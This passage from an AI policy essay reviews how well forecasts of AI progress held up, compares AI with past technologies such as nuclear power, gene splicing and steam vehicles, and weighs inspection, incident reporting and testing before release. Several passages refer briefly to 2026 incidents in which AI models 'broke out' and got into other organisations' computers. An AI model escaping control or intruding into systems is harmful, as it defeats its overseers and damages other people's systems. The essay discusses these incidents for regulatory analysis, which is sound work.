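Both groups, however, overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.6 million tonnes in 2024, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, and the pooled forecasts did not clearly beat it either. The formula did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen.

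The institute found no link between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on long-run risk. An official therefore cannot use a forecaster's record on benchmark questions to decide whether to believe their warning about human extinction.

One-year forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the answers of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress.

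| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI rates a model "high" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% likely | Yes |
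| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did worst on the questions most relevant to regulators. They underestimated AI models' hacking ability and how much models could help people trying to make weapons. They also overestimated public concern, which legislators tend to follow. OpenAI's own ratings determined the answers to the risk questions, and nobody could score the one on persuasion because the company removed that category from its framework during the year.

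Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it somewhat, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When a leader predicted that something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Todd co-founded an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, but he also rates his own 2025 forecasts as too slow.

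The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey taken between 20 April and 11 May. Respondents forecast the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May the research group METR reported that a new Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. About 84 per cent of the progress that the median expert expected by the end of the year had happened before the survey closed.

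Respondents to the same survey also forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive, meaning a commercial system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert put its arrival at 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster put it at 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 and 25 per cent gives roughly a one in five chance by 2039, which is high enough for an agency to start preparing now.

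Individual forecasters also revise their dates quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of the project's researchers moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028 within three months. An agency that plans around a single date will have to keep changing its plans. It would do better to decide in advance how to respond when a model reaches a measured ability, such as completing a full day's software work unaided.

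### Choosing a history

People who propose AI rules often justify them by comparing AI with an older technology. At RAND, an American research organisation, Vermeer examined four such comparisons, which he chose mainly because influential people were already using them. He asked how dangerous each technology was, how much it cost to compete, and whether governments could control some physical part of it.

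Vermeer matches three possible futures for AI with past technologies. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, he suggests an international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites. If it poses little risk, governments could leave most of its governance to private standards groups, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap, he prefers the approach taken with gene splicing, in which trusted scientific bodies help researchers agree on limits. He warns against copying the failed export controls on encryption.

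Today's AI fits both the first and third descriptions. The largest models need huge numbers of specialised chips, physical goods that officials can track, but DeepSeek R1 shows that others can approach the same ability for far less. Hardware controls can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but governments should not count on them to prevent it.

Vermeer considers agreement about risk as important as hardware. Biologists heeded the call for a moratorium on gene splicing because their community was small and mostly agreed that there was a risk. A 2023 open letter asked laboratories to pause work on the largest AI models, but even many of its signatories ignored it. Vermeer thought that a serious incident might change this. The 2026 breakouts were a mild incident of this kind, and the Commission first responded by sending questions.

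Bommasani and colleagues draw lessons from the histories of tobacco, energy and the internet. Tobacco companies hid evidence about smoking, and energy companies kept their own forecasts of climate change to themselves, so the researchers recommend that governments use industry's expertise but have outsiders check its claims. The internet's designers left out security when only a small, trusted group used the network. The researchers cite a 1976 article that counted 339 computer crimes, as well as the Morris worm of 1988, which disabled 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. They conclude that policymakers missed a chance to act early.

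Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project called this "really bad history" in a review of the March 2025 draft. The internet's basic protocol did not exist in 1975, the public could not use the network, and AT&T still had its monopoly. Nobody could have known which problems a global network would have thirty years later. Mueller also thinks that early control would have let telephone companies and authoritarian governments shape the internet to suit themselves. He argues that regulators can anticipate problems at most three or four years ahead and should otherwise respond to them as they arise, one application at a time.

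Mueller is right about the dates. The final report still claims that researchers had identified the weaknesses behind the worm "decades earlier in the history of the internet", which would put the discovery before the internet existed. But he goes too far in rejecting early action, because an agency can sometimes tell who will have the power to do harm before it knows what the harm will be. The FCC, for example, helped the internet by limiting AT&T's power, without having to predict what people would build.

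Events have also weakened Mueller's case against rules for models themselves. He wrote that there was no evidence that the most advanced models had fundamentally changed areas such as malware, and that safety rules should fit particular uses, such as flight control. The models that broke out in 2026 were not yet part of any application. His limit of three or four years still leaves plenty to do, since most of the new laws address AI's near-term abilities.

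Lindsey gives earlier examples. Congress passed a vague law on steamboat boilers in 1838, made it more specific in 1852 and created a central system of oversight only in 1871. The federal food and drug law of 1906 required sellers to label ingredients truthfully but not to prove that a medicine worked. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required a person carrying a red flag to walk in front of every self-propelled vehicle, and limited these vehicles to two miles an hour in towns. Parliament wrote the law for steam engines of up to 14 tons, but it also covered the much lighter cars of the 1890s until its repeal in 1896.

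Like a compute threshold, the Red Flag Act put machines that posed very different levels of danger into a single category. Horse-carriage operators and railways had lobbied for it, much as the railways later lobbied against trucks. Lindsey does not try to prove the common claim that the act made Britain lose its lead in cars.

These laws are weaker evidence about forecasts because boilers had exploded and steam vehicles had killed people before legislators acted. Lindsey also draws conflicting lessons, favoring proof of safety before release because of the food and drug case but warning against strict rules made without evidence because of the Red Flag Act. The technical expertise, central oversight and regular revision he recommends would improve any rule, but would not help a legislator decide whether to risk allowing unsafe products or imposing needlessly strict rules.

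### Speed

Slow revision will be a bigger problem for AI than it was for earlier technologies. The NIH and the EPA both took years to revise their rules, and a delay that long in AI would leave a rule several generations of models behind. California's yearly review is closer to the right pace, although it would work better if the reviewing department could change the numbers itself.

Guidance and adjustable thresholds suit AI at least as well as they suited cryptocurrency and gene-edited plants. Short-range forecasts are also more useful because AI changes quickly, and one-year forecasts have been fairly accurate for drones and AI benchmarks. An agency could publish such forecasts every quarter and score their accuracy.

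Agencies have to hire experts before a warning comes, because there will be no time to do it afterward. The Commission's AI Office existed before the breakouts of 2026, but if it opens a formal case, it will have taken about six months from the first disclosed breach to do so.

### A handful of developers

Only a few companies train the most capable models, which makes supervision easier than it was for hobby drones. Lindsey suggests copying the American nuclear regulator, which keeps inspectors permanently at each site but has them report to managers elsewhere. A similar arrangement at four or five AI laboratories would cost little compared with what those companies spend.

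The small number of AI companies does not make a voluntary pause more likely. Unlike the biologists of 1974, these companies do not depend on public money, and they compete with one another. A government that wants them to stop will therefore need legal power to order it. Having so few companies also makes regulatory capture easier.

Rules written only for the leading developers may not last either. If others keep reproducing the previous year's best model for a few million dollars, the number of developers that matter will grow. Agencies should learn to test models now, because testing will still be useful when there are too many companies to inspect.

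### Evidence that firms hold

The public knows about the breakouts because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them. The disclosures speak well of both companies but do not show how many other incidents went unreported. The EPA found with nanomaterials that most firms report nothing when reporting is voluntary. CAISI and the British institute have better access than the EPA had, but their access still depends on the companies' consent.

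The older cases support legal duties to report, and the point applies just as much to AI. The British fertility regulator learned about new techniques because clinics needed licences. California's incident reports and the Commission's power to demand documents are weaker ways to get this kind of information. Bommasani and colleagues warn that organisations under-report even when reporting is compulsory, and suggest starting with a narrow list of incidents and widening it as reports come in. Any such list should include cases where a model gets into another organisation's computers, even if nobody is hurt.

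Outside researchers can supply some of the missing evidence, but many companies' terms of service prohibit them from probing models for safety flaws. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for this work. Mueller disagrees with much of the California report but supports it on this point.

### Harms that cannot be undone

Most harm from AI so far has been repairable. For example, a company can restore its computers after an AI model breaks into them. The FAA's gradual approach to commercial drones is a good precedent for handling harms like these.

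Thierer's default of allowing a technology and correcting it later fails if the first serious mistake is permanent. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies, just as governments could not recall encryption software. If the model later turns out to help people make a biological weapon, the problem cannot be fixed afterwards. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for models whose weights will be published.

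Even a small risk can justify a modest test. Suppose that testing a model costs $10 million and halves the chance that it causes a $1 billion disaster, the level of damage named in SB 53. The test pays for itself if the original chance was above 2 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and no forecaster could prove that the chance was 2 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent.

Agencies can also follow Collingridge's advice and prefer the decision that is easier to correct. Delaying a harmless model by two months hurts its developer and users, but the government can still allow its release afterwards. The NIH's strict rules of 1976 did more damage because they lasted for years after the evidence had changed. Any power to delay a model should therefore expire unless the agency renews it with new evidence.
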